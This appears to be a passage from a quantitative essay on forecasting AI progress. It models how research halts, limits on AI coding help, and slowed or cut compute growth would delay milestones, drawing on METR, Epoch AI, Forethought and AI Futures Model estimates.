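Developers who stop all research for six months when the multiplier is 20 forgo ten human-only years of progress. If they then resume where they left off and at the same speed, the halt delays every later milestone by six months. A six-month halt before AI gives any help also delays every milestone by six months, but forgoes only half a year of progress.

Calendar delay is the right measure of how much time people have to prepare. Parliaments, courts and safety inspectors don't work 20 times faster when AI research does, so the halt gives them six extra months in either case. Calling it a ten-year delay would greatly exaggerate how much they could do in that time.

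Forgone progress better measures how much less capable AI will be on a given date. It shows what users miss during the halt and how far a developer that stops falls behind one that continues. At a multiplier of 20, the developer that continues makes as much progress in six months as human researchers alone would make in ten years.

If a halt applies only to making AI more capable, AI systems could help people prepare by continuing to do safety research. Six months might then produce up to ten years' worth of safety research at the human-only pace, provided AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. It might not, since success is often harder to check in safety research than in capabilities research.

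### From faster coding to faster progress

The progress multiplier is hard to observe, so forecasters often infer it from how much AI speeds up coding. But AI progress speeds up less than coding does, because coding is only part of research, research also needs compute, and software is only one source of progress.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR worked through the first of these losses, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work:

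research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

In this model, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times the output. Researchers still spend half their time coding, so producing eight times the code means coding eight times as fast.

The result is lower if every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. With coding eight times faster, work that took one hour, half of it coding, now takes 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 = 0.56 hours, so output rises only 1.78 times. Even if coding took no time, output would only double.

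Fixed proportions don't fit Anthropic's figures, however. If every result needed the same amount of code, researchers would produce only 1.78 times as much code, not 8 times. Either extra code can replace some other work, or much of the new code contributes little to research.

Economists measure how readily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 in the simple model above. Kwa's formulas show why it matters whether the 8 refers to coding speed or to the amount of code:

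| Elasticity of substitution | Output if coding is 8 times faster | Output if researchers produce 8 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 times | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2.18 times | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 2.83 times | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.50 times | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. If they still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. The amount of code is therefore a better indicator of total output than coding speed is, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly and the new code is as useful as the old.

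That condition may not hold, because AI systems often write more lines than people for the same function. If this inflates Anthropic's figure by a factor of 1.83 and AI helps least with the most important code, Kwa calculates an output gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. His central estimate is about 2.5 times. Nate Rush, his colleague at METR, suspects that code output has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 once wordiness and low-value code are removed. The simple model would then give an output gain of 1.6 times.

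Better measurements will be hard to get. METR (2026) used separate survey questions for speed and for the value of what people produce, since someone can finish many more tasks without producing much more value. Epoch AI estimated how long engineers would have needed to write OpenAI's Codex code without AI. It treats this estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

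The next loss occurs because research also depends on compute. Greenblatt suggests that research speed rises with researcher output to the power of about 0.55, with compute accounting for the rest. If researchers produce 2.83 times as much, software research then becomes 1.77 times as fast, which is close to the 1.78 for fixed proportions only by coincidence. By this estimate, doubling the speed of software research would require researchers to produce 3.5 times as much. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

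Finally, AI help speeds up only the software half of AI progress, not the growth in training compute. The whole chain is then:

| | Code partly replaces other work | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed | 8 | 8 |
| Researcher output | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Speed of software research | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.4 | 1.2 |

METR later found that development at Anthropic has sped up about 1.9 times, mostly because of AI, a speedup well above either result. For AI help alone to produce that speedup through this chain, researchers would need to produce about 6.5 times as much as without AI. AI help may have grown a lot between spring and November, or gains in researchers' output may speed up development more than these exponents imply.

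The chain can also be used to check the AI 2027 forecast. Coding 100 times faster gives 10 times the researcher output and makes software research about 3.5 times as fast, compared with 5 times in the forecast. Starting the first gap with a multiplier of 3.5 instead of 5 lengthens it from nearly five months to six. The forecast doesn't depend much on the starting multiplier, because the multiplier soon rises.

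### Restricting AI help

Suppose a rule limits AI help so that the coding speedup falls from 8 to 4. In the model where code partly replaces other work, researcher output falls from 2.83 to 2 times its level without AI. Software research slows from 1.77 to 1.46 times its speed without AI, and overall progress slows from 1.39 to 1.23 times. Halving the coding speedup thus slows AI progress by only 11% and delays a milestone a year away by about six weeks. Banning AI help with coding altogether would slow progress by 28% and delay the same milestone by four to five months.

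These delays assume that AI help would otherwise have stayed constant. If it would have grown, the restriction also prevents that growth, and the delay is longer. But the research law implies that developers recover some of the lost time, which shortens the delay.

The same ban would cause a much longer delay if it began after AI had taken over research. In the AI 2027 forecast, getting from SAR to SIAR would take 19 years without AI help, instead of about four months. Under a rule that allowed AI help but held the multiplier at 5, the forecast's 118 years of human-only research would still take nearly 24 calendar years. But the human-only times assume that compute stays fixed. Developers would probably acquire far more of it over two decades, so 24 years is too long an estimate for the arrival of superintelligence under such a rule.

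A company forced to give up AI might also work more slowly at first than its engineers did before they had it. In a study that paid open-source developers to do some of their work without AI, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% were holding back tasks they didn't want to do that way.

### How much progress fits into one year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, estimates the speed of research after full automation without listing milestones. It starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute constant from then on. Its simulations give these chances:

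| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A "year of progress" here means the gains of a recent year, half from compute and half from software. With compute fixed, software has to supply both halves, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to average 20 times its recent rate of improvement.

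The simulations draw four inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on parallel AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speedup is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. In a simple model with the median inputs, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress only 2.8 times, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and share the same compute. Having them think 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15. Survey-based estimates ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

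The returns determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down. In the research law introduced earlier, growth in software efficiency S equals research effort R divided by S^φ. Once AI does the research, better software also supplies more research labour, and with compute fixed, R grows as S^p, where p is the exponent on parallel labour. The law becomes:

growth of S ∝ S^(p − φ)

Progress accelerates if p is larger than φ. The "returns" are p ÷ φ, so a median p of 0.3 and median returns of 1.2 imply a φ of 0.25. Davidson and Houlden also assume that returns fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. In the median case, returns drop below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, and progress slows from then on.

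Software, measured by how much AI labour it provides, has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speedup cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Three years of overall progress corresponds to 24 doublings. With every input at its median, these take about ten months in total, with the early doublings getting slightly shorter and the later ones longer. If a restriction cut the initial speedup from 8 to 4, every doubling would take twice as long, and the same progress would take about 20 months.

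The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it by guessing how much more efficiently AI could learn than a human brain, and their range extends far beyond any gain in training efficiency so far. But they also hold compute fixed, which probably makes their projected progress too slow. When they let AI's contribution to research grow gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, though they also used more optimistic inputs in that version.

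They estimate roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. They equate the move from a superhuman coder to a SIAR with about six years of progress at recent rates, while the same move is 23 human-only years in the AI 2027 forecast. Recent years have benefited from growing compute and staff, which the human-only scenario excludes, so a year of recent progress includes much more progress than a human-only year. Dividing the six years by a multiplier meant for human-only years therefore gives a date that is much too early.

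### Steps that AI cannot shorten

A common objection to large multipliers is that some research steps must happen one after another, and each takes a minimum amount of time. By this argument, if data collection takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research overall can never run more than ten times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this treats the list of tasks as fixed. An AI with much better judgement could choose experiments that each teach researchers twice as much, and progress would double even if every experiment took as long as before. This is a good answer to the claim that the multiplier has a fixed ceiling. However, even an ideal researcher would need some experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones, and crossing the gap can't take less time than that sequence. A forecaster can count these steps separately:

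calendar time = time for unavoidable steps + (remaining human-only time ÷ multiplier)

If six months of the four-year gap in the opening example can't be shortened, and the remaining work is again split evenly between multipliers of 5 and 20, crossing the gap takes a little over 11 months instead of six. Halving the speed of the remaining work then adds about five months.

Unavoidable steps cause the largest proportional delays where the multiplier is highest. The AI 2027 forecast allows about two months for the final 95 years of human-only research. If superintelligence required another two-month training run that could not overlap with other work, this final stage would take twice as long, but the whole takeoff would take only about a sixth longer.

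Developers could use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and including this in the Forethought model hardly changes its results. But the model includes no pauses to understand a new system or check that it is safe. If a regulator required a two-month review of each new generation, with development stopped during the review, five generations would take ten months longer at any multiplier.

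## When compute grows more slowly than before

AI developers have multiplied their compute every year for most of a decade, and extending the trend in AI progress from those years assumes that compute will keep growing as fast. If compute grows more slowly from now on, progress should fall below the trend. How far below depends on how much of the past progress came from compute, including software improvements that came from experiments run on it.

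In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that when the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of METR's time horizon halves too.

### Why the time horizon slows in proportion

Call the time horizon H, and suppose that it rises as a power of effective compute, which is software efficiency S times training compute C:

H grows as (S × C)^γ

Whitfill and colleagues estimate the exponent γ (gamma) at about 0.45, so tenfold more effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With a power of a product, growth rates add up:

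growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of S)

Under the research law, the growth rate of S settles at the growth rate of research effort R divided by φ. With experiment compute X as the only input, R grows as X^a, so S ends up growing at a ÷ φ times the growth rate of X. If developers expand training and experiments at the same rate g, then:

growth of H = γ × (1 + a ÷ φ) × g

The coefficient on g stays the same when compute growth slows, so halving g halves the growth of H. Halving software growth alone would remove only about a quarter of progress. Slower compute growth removes more because it limits training directly and also slows software progress by limiting experiments.

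A forecaster can use the result without knowing γ, a or φ, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth already contains them:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

The formula uses relative growth rates, so if compute used to triple every year, half the old growth rate means multiplying by 1.73 a year (the square root of 3), not by 1.5. A drop to 1.5-fold growth would leave only 37% of the old rate and stretch a doubling time of four months to almost eleven.

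### What has to hold for the result to be right

The most important assumption is that experiment compute alone drives software progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, so Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until one begins, if one ever does. The formula can help date the arrival of a milestone such as the superhuman AI researcher, but not what comes after it.

Another version of the model includes labour, giving it two-thirds of the weight in research effort and compute one-third. It assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth slows. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The exact figure depends on how fast compute was growing before the slowdown. If it was tripling every year, the same formula gives 41%. If investors who buy fewer chips also pay for fewer researchers, the figure returns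 to 50%.

Neither version accounts for AI labour. If AI help makes total research labour triple every year, and this continues when compute growth slows, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by only about a third. The true effect is probably larger, since AI researchers run on the same chips, but some recent evidence does point to a weaker link between compute and progress. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which wouldn't happen if progress were strictly proportional to compute growth.

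The formula also assumes that developers keep the ratio of training compute to experiment compute fixed. When that ratio changes, the formula stays accurate only if developers divide compute in line with the returns to each use, which on these estimates means almost evenly. But in another variant, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of the total. A developer starting from that split could move chips from experiments to training and keep the time horizon growing faster than total compute suggests, at least until too few chips were left to move.

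Finally, the inputs to the past ratio are rough. The compute series for OpenAI comes from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Converting dollars into computing operations required guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them.

### A test on two families of models

The power law is the part of the argument that Whitfill and colleagues could test directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 come in several sizes. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but very different amounts of training compute, so S is fixed and only C varies. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

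For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope shared by all of them then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so the larger models had less text relative to their size. Correcting for this raised the fit to 94.9%, but some signs of levelling off remained.

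This is decent evidence for the power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It is not evidence about how experiments improve software, because the comparison deliberately holds software fixed. Whitfill and colleagues used the slope to estimate the speed of algorithmic progress and got the 3.5-fold a year mentioned earlier, but with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### From OpenAI's spending plans to dates

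One projection of a realistic slowdown uses OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending up to 2030, which became public in September 2025. It assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that spending after 2030 will keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028, and then its growth slows.

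| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the work towards them happens after 2028. Requiring 80% reliability has the same effect as requiring longer tasks.

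The last row comes from letting γ fall as training compute rises, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (97.2%). Reaching a given time horizon then takes more compute, and the extra has to be added during the years when compute grows slowly. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and as an upper bound if returns increase. Data from two families of open models isn't enough to determine whether returns diminish or increase. METR's trend has become steeper since 2024, which fits poorly with diminishing returns unless something else was speeding up progress.

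These dates assume a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but more recent estimates are mostly around four. At four months, AI would manage one-month tasks in 2027, before compute growth slows on this path, and the four-year delay disappears. The spending plan is also out of date. Whitfill and colleagues called the scenario illustrative, and their web calculator converts any other spending path into time horizons, so forecasters can substitute a newer plan.

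### A slowdown worked through

This example again starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, doubling every four months. After one year, compute growth halves, and we assume for now that the doubling time immediately rises to eight months.

The time horizon doubles three times in the first year, before the slowdown starts. Reaching one month of work (167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, so 0.4 of a doubling remains. With the slowdown, this last part takes three months rather than one and a half. AI therefore reaches the milestone in early July 2027 instead of mid-May.

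Reaching a time horizon of one year of work, or 2,000 hours, takes seven doublings, and four of them remain. Those four take 32 months instead of 16, which delays the milestone by about 16 months, from July 2028 to November 2029.

When growth halves, the delay equals the time that would have remained at the old speed. More generally, if growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate:

delay = time remaining at the old rate × (1/f − 1)

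The delay is much longer if AI must complete the tasks more reliably. If the time horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth of the one at 50%, it starts at 3.2 hours. Reaching one-month tasks then takes 5.7 doublings, and the same slowdown delays them by almost 11 months instead of a month and a half.

### If compute stops growing altogether

A ban on new data centres would nearly stop compute growth while leaving developers with the chips they have. The AI Futures Model gives a rough estimate of the delay. With the inputs Kokotajlo favoured when the model came out, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.3 years later. The next table shows the results when both experiment compute and training compute stop growing.

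| Growth stops | Automated Coder | Wait after the stop | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | no stop | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | about 12 years instead of about 3 | well over 5 years |

The slowdown factor N for reaching the Automated Coder is about 4 for a stop in 2027 and less than 2 for a stop in 2029. Stopping two years earlier adds about eight years of delay. The figures in the last column are probably too short relative to the default, because the model doesn't include AI systems that speed up chip design and so leaves out the effect of losing them.

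Simple arithmetic also gives a fourfold slowdown. About half of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute, which would stop contributing once it stopped growing, and the rest comes from software progress. If half of software progress also depends on growing compute, progress continues at a quarter of its old speed.

We can use the AI Futures Model to check whether half is the right share for software. In the model, ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, an estimate based on interviews and surveys of researchers. A hundred times as much coding labour only doubles research effort, or perhaps triples it after allowing for other research staff. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold, and the model projects that these rates will slow to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. Over that period, compute adds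 roughly 40% to research effort each year and labour adds roughly 15%. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so only about 30% of that growth would remain if compute stopped growing.

That would suggest that software progress falls to 30% of its old rate, not 50%, though the fall is gradual. On the day compute stops growing, a company has as many chips as the day before, and its software improves just as fast. It loses the compute it would have added in later years. Progress slows over those years because improvements keep getting harder to find and research effort no longer grows fast enough to make up for it.

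The research law gives the path. If software was growing at its steady rate before the stop, then with these numbers it continues as follows:

| Years after compute stops growing | Software growth compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 12 | 34% |

Software growth averages about half its old rate over the first 12 years, so the simple arithmetic works for a stop in 2027. It averages 77% of its old rate over the 2.2 years that matter for a stop in 2029.

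Training compute has some momentum too. In the AI Futures Model, C is everything spent on training so far, and that total keeps rising when yearly spending levels off. If spending had been tripling every year, the total would still double in the first year after growth stopped and rise by about half in the second. Including this gives about a third of the old speed over 12 years, instead of a quarter. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which mainly analyzes sudden cuts, argues that the model overstates progress after spending levels off, because it multiplies the whole total by today's S and so treats past training as if it had used today's methods.

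The simple arithmetic also ignores automation. AI labour would replace some of the lost growth in research effort, making the slowdown milder. In the model, however, coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold without more experiments. These effects may roughly cancel, but the close match between the full simulation and the simple arithmetic deserves little weight.

The 2039 date also depends on how far away the Automated Coder was to begin with. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 by April 2026. With that median, a stop at the start of 2027 would leave a year and a half of ordinary progress still to be made, about as much as the 2029 stop leaves in the original run. The delay would probably be one or two years instead of nine.

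### Testing whether the lag is short

Whitfill and colleagues leave the lag out of their formula because they put its half-life at a matter of months, and only slightly longer once compute slows. The research law makes it possible to check this. After compute growth halves, half of the resulting drop in software growth has taken place after:

0.41 ÷ (a × new growth rate of X)

The growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so compute that triples every year grows at 1.10, and half of that is 0.55. If a is 1, the answer is about nine months, in line with the claim. If a is 0.4, as in the AI Futures Model, the answer is 22 months, which is too long to ignore when the milestone may be two years away.

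The lag is longer if compute and labour stop growing entirely. Software growth then halves after 1 divided by the old growth rate of research effort, or about two years with the numbers above. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the limits to compute growth, independently guessed, with low confidence, that the lag would be two to three years, partly because companies would learn to make better use of the staff and chips they already had. The same commenter expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers also need time to learn to carry out much larger training runs.

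The lag may be shorter than this, because some methods help more at larger scales. Multiplying S by C assumes that software efficiency helps small and large training runs equally. But MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) came from methods that help more as compute rises. Methods that help equally at every scale contributed less than a tenfold gain in all, under 10% of the total. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from applying a few old ideas with more compute, and that part would slow as soon as compute growth did.

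Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that software improves very roughly half as fast when measured at a small, fixed amount of compute. Nearly all of that slower improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most software progress. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

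The example with a one-year time horizon helps to see how much all this matters. Suppose training and software each supply half of the growth, compute had been tripling every year, and training slows immediately. Only the treatment of software varies:

| How software responds when compute growth halves | Delay to one-year tasks |
|---|---|
| Slows at once | 16 months |
| Slows gradually, a = 1 | 10 months |
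| Slows gradually, a = 0.4 | 8 months |
| Half slows at once, half gradually with a = 0.4 | 11 months |

Even when the lag is only months, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it removes more than a third of the delay. Their formula is reliable for milestones many years into a slowdown, but it gives dates that are too late for milestones within two or three years of the slowdown's start.

### Why compute may slow down without any restriction

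Compute can't keep multiplying forever, and several people have tried to estimate when its growth will slow. Epoch AI, in an essay from 2025, looks at lead times, meaning the time between planning an AI model and deploying it. Larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
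| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold expansion will pay, so they are likely to expand in steps and see how much the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one. Longer lead times slow growth by making investors wait longer for that information. They would not have this effect if investors committed to the whole expansion immediately.

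In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would push this back to around 2035. The delay is about five years because the waits accumulate from one step to the next; adding a single year for each tenfold increase would give less than two. Over the whole decade, the relative growth rate of compute would then be about half what it was before, which Whitfill and colleagues' formula converts into half the growth of the time horizon.

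The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one or two years is normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, a government could provide funds in advance, and AI or robots might speed up construction. Better benchmarks could also let investors judge a system's commercial value before anyone deploys it. Epoch AI thinks the true increase in lead times might be half its estimate, but still expects a slowdown.

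Lead times limit a company's total compute before they limit its training compute. The company could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total, which would leave less for experiments. A forecaster might see no effect on capabilities during that period, even though the loss of experiments would slow software progress in later years.

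Nesov approaches the same question through money. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The data centre being built for it in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in raw compute in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the remaining growth comes from higher spending. The Abilene site costs $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs keep rising at the same pace, a leading training system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure just about plausible, but the 2030 figure plausible only if AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

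When spending stops rising, compute growth falls back to 1.4-fold a year, 3.7 times slower than before on a logarithmic scale. Training systems should become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. By the formula above, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would eventually double every 15 months.

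A commenter argued that this was too pessimistic, because chip production will keep expanding and chip makers' profit margins will shrink. Nesov agreed that growth of about 1.55-fold a year was plausible, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to 2045 and give a doubling time of about a year. Another reader suggested that growth could instead be slower, because better chips also depend on research, and funding for that research might level off if spending on chips does. Nesov's calculation assumes that AI disappoints commercially, which he doesn't particularly expect.

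Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, bases his forecast on growth slowing down. He estimates that AI able to do all remote work would bring in about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant relative rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But young industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s, and then their growth became ten times slower. Erdil therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the previous one. Seven doublings that would take seven years at a constant rate then take 26 years. His median estimate is that remote work will be automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

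Erdil also doubts that software could make up for slower compute, because many important methods take large experiments to discover and work only at large scale. He gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for several months within the next decade while compute no more than doubles. He based his argument for slower revenue growth partly on Nvidia, whose revenue had been rising by a steady amount each quarter rather than a steady percentage.

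### How much probability falls before 2030

If compute growth slows around 2030, AI is most likely to cross important thresholds before then, while its inputs are growing fastest. Someone who accepts this will put a large share of their probability on the next few years and a smaller share on each year afterwards.

A forecaster at the start of 2027 might think a milestone needs between 0 and 8 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every distance equally likely. If effective compute grows by 1 order of magnitude a year, the milestone has a 12.5% chance of arriving in each of the next eight years. If growth instead slows to a quarter of that speed at the start of 2030, the chance of arrival before 2030 is still 37.5%, but each later year gets only about 3%. The median moves from the start of 2031 to the start of 2034, and the date by which the forecaster is 90% confident the milestone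 will have arrived moves from early 2034 to late 2046.

So a slowdown can leave the chance of early arrival unchanged and still add more than a decade to the late end of a forecast. The shift in the median alone does not show this.

The argument is weakest on the date it assumes for the slowdown. Spending in 2026 showed little sign of one. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, which is close to the pace that Nesov thought could not last much beyond 2029 and hard to reconcile with chip sales that rise by a constant amount. This growth doesn't refute the arguments from lead times or funding limits, since both should take effect mainly at the end of the decade. But a forecast that compute growth will slow as early as 2026 or 2027 needs a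 specific reason.

However, experiments get only part of total capacity, because serving customers uses the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, though the estimate is very uncertain. If companies serve more customers and run fewer experiments, research could slow down while the number of data centres is still growing. If they instead use the income from higher prices to build more data centres, compute growth could last longer than in Nesov's figures. In the example above, postponing the slowdown from 2030 to 2032 would return the median to the start of 2031, because half of the probability would then fall before the slowdown began.

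## When compute is cut to a lower level

A cut takes away chips that developers already use, so it slows research from the first day. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that a tenfold cut in one company's research compute would make the time between AI milestones about 6 times as long (median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8). Research compute here means the chips that run experiments, run AI researchers and train the final systems, but not the chips that serve customers.

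A company that would have needed two years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence would therefore need about 12 years after the cut, or between 7 and 16 using the interval. The two years must come from a comparison case in which the company's compute and staff stop growing on the day it builds the Automated Coder. Ordinary forecasts assume that both keep growing, so multiplying one by 6 gives the wrong date.

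A compute cut two years before the Automated Coder slows progress by a smaller factor, about 5, because people still do more of the research at that stage and the cut doesn't remove them.

### How to count past training

The original AI Futures Model was not suited to estimating the effect of a cut because it applied today's software efficiency to all of a developer's past training. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the Open Philanthropy takeoff model and GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the wider economy, do the same by calculating effective compute as S × C.

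Adding up training compute from different years without adjusting for better methods causes little error while compute grows quickly. If yearly training compute triples every year, two-thirds of the total comes from the past year, when methods were nearly as good as today's. After a cut, most of the total comes from earlier years, when methods were worse.

Take a company that spends 1, 3 and 9 units of compute on training in three successive years, while its software efficiency goes from 1 to 2 to 4. Multiplying the total by the latest software efficiency gives 13 × 4 = 52 units of effective compute. The newer method from the AI Futures Project counts each year's training at that year's software efficiency and adds up the results:

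E = sum over all past years of (T × S in that year)

For this company, E is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 43. The next table shows the company's fourth year. Without a cut, it uses 27 units and reaches a software efficiency of 8. With a tenfold cut, it uses 0.9 units, and its software efficiency rises only to 6 because it can run fewer experiments.

| How to calculate E | After year 3 | After year 4, no cut | After year 4, with the cut |
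|---|---|---|---|
| Add up T × S | 43 | 259 (6 times as much) | 48 (13% more) |
| Multiply C by S, keeping past training in C | 52 | 320 (6 times as much) | 83 (60% more) |
| Multiply C by S, cutting past training tenfold too | 52 | 320 (6 times as much) | 13 (75% less) |

Without a cut, the methods agree about growth. With one, they disagree even about whether the company's AI gets better or worse.

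A company that loses chips still has its best system, and can train it further and use it for research. Reducing the total tenfold overstates the slowdown because it treats the company as if it had deleted that system and had to train a new one on the smaller budget.

Leaving past training in the total makes the opposite mistake. Almost all of the 60% gain comes from applying the rise in software efficiency, from 4 to 6, to the 13 units from earlier years. But a new training method does not improve training runs that are already finished. A company has to spend compute on the method to benefit from it, and after the cut it can do so at only a tenth of the old rate. The newer model adds up T × S so that a method counts only from the moment the company trains with it.

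### Progress after the cut

In the newer model, the rate of progress is the effective compute that the company adds per year, divided by what it already has:

r = T × S ÷ E

On the day of a tenfold cut, T falls to a tenth, while S and E stay where they were. Progress therefore falls tenfold at once. What happens next follows from the growth rates of the three quantities:

growth of r = growth of T + growth of S − r

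T is constant after the cut, so r rises while software efficiency grows faster than effective compute, and levels off once they grow at the same rate. Software growth also falls when experiments have less compute, but by less than tenfold, so progress partly recovers.

Suppose software efficiency and effective compute both grew by 1 OOM a year before the cut, with compute constant. If the elasticity a is 0.4, research effort falls to 40% of its old level, and software growth falls to 0.4 OOMs a year. If it stays there, progress recovers like this:

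| Years after the cut | Rate of progress (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|
| Just before | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Half of the recovery takes about 21 months. Over the first five years the company gains 1.4 OOMs, compared with 5 without the cut.

The real recovery would be weaker because software growth would fall below 0.4. With less compute for training, the company needs better software to reach a given capability, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

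### Deriving the slowdown factor

The derivation compares two companies at the same capability level. Both have constant compute, but one has k times less than the other. Both have also settled into the long-run pattern in which progress follows software growth, so the ratio of their software growth rates equals the slowdown factor N.

Under the research law, software growth is R ÷ S^φ. The company with less compute is slower for two reasons. It has k^a times less research effort, and its software is already better by some factor q, which makes further improvements q^φ times harder:

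N = k^a × q^φ

To find q, note that the company trains with a k-th of the compute but takes N times as long. Its software therefore has to make up only for the remaining shortfall, and q = k ÷ N. With a tenfold cut and a fivefold slowdown, for instance, the company needs software twice as good as the other company's at the same capability. Substituting this for q gives:

N = k^a × (k ÷ N)^φ

N^(1 + φ) = k^(a + φ)

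N = k^((a + φ) ÷ (1 + φ))

Capability has dropped out, so N is the same however advanced the AI is, provided a and φ don't change.

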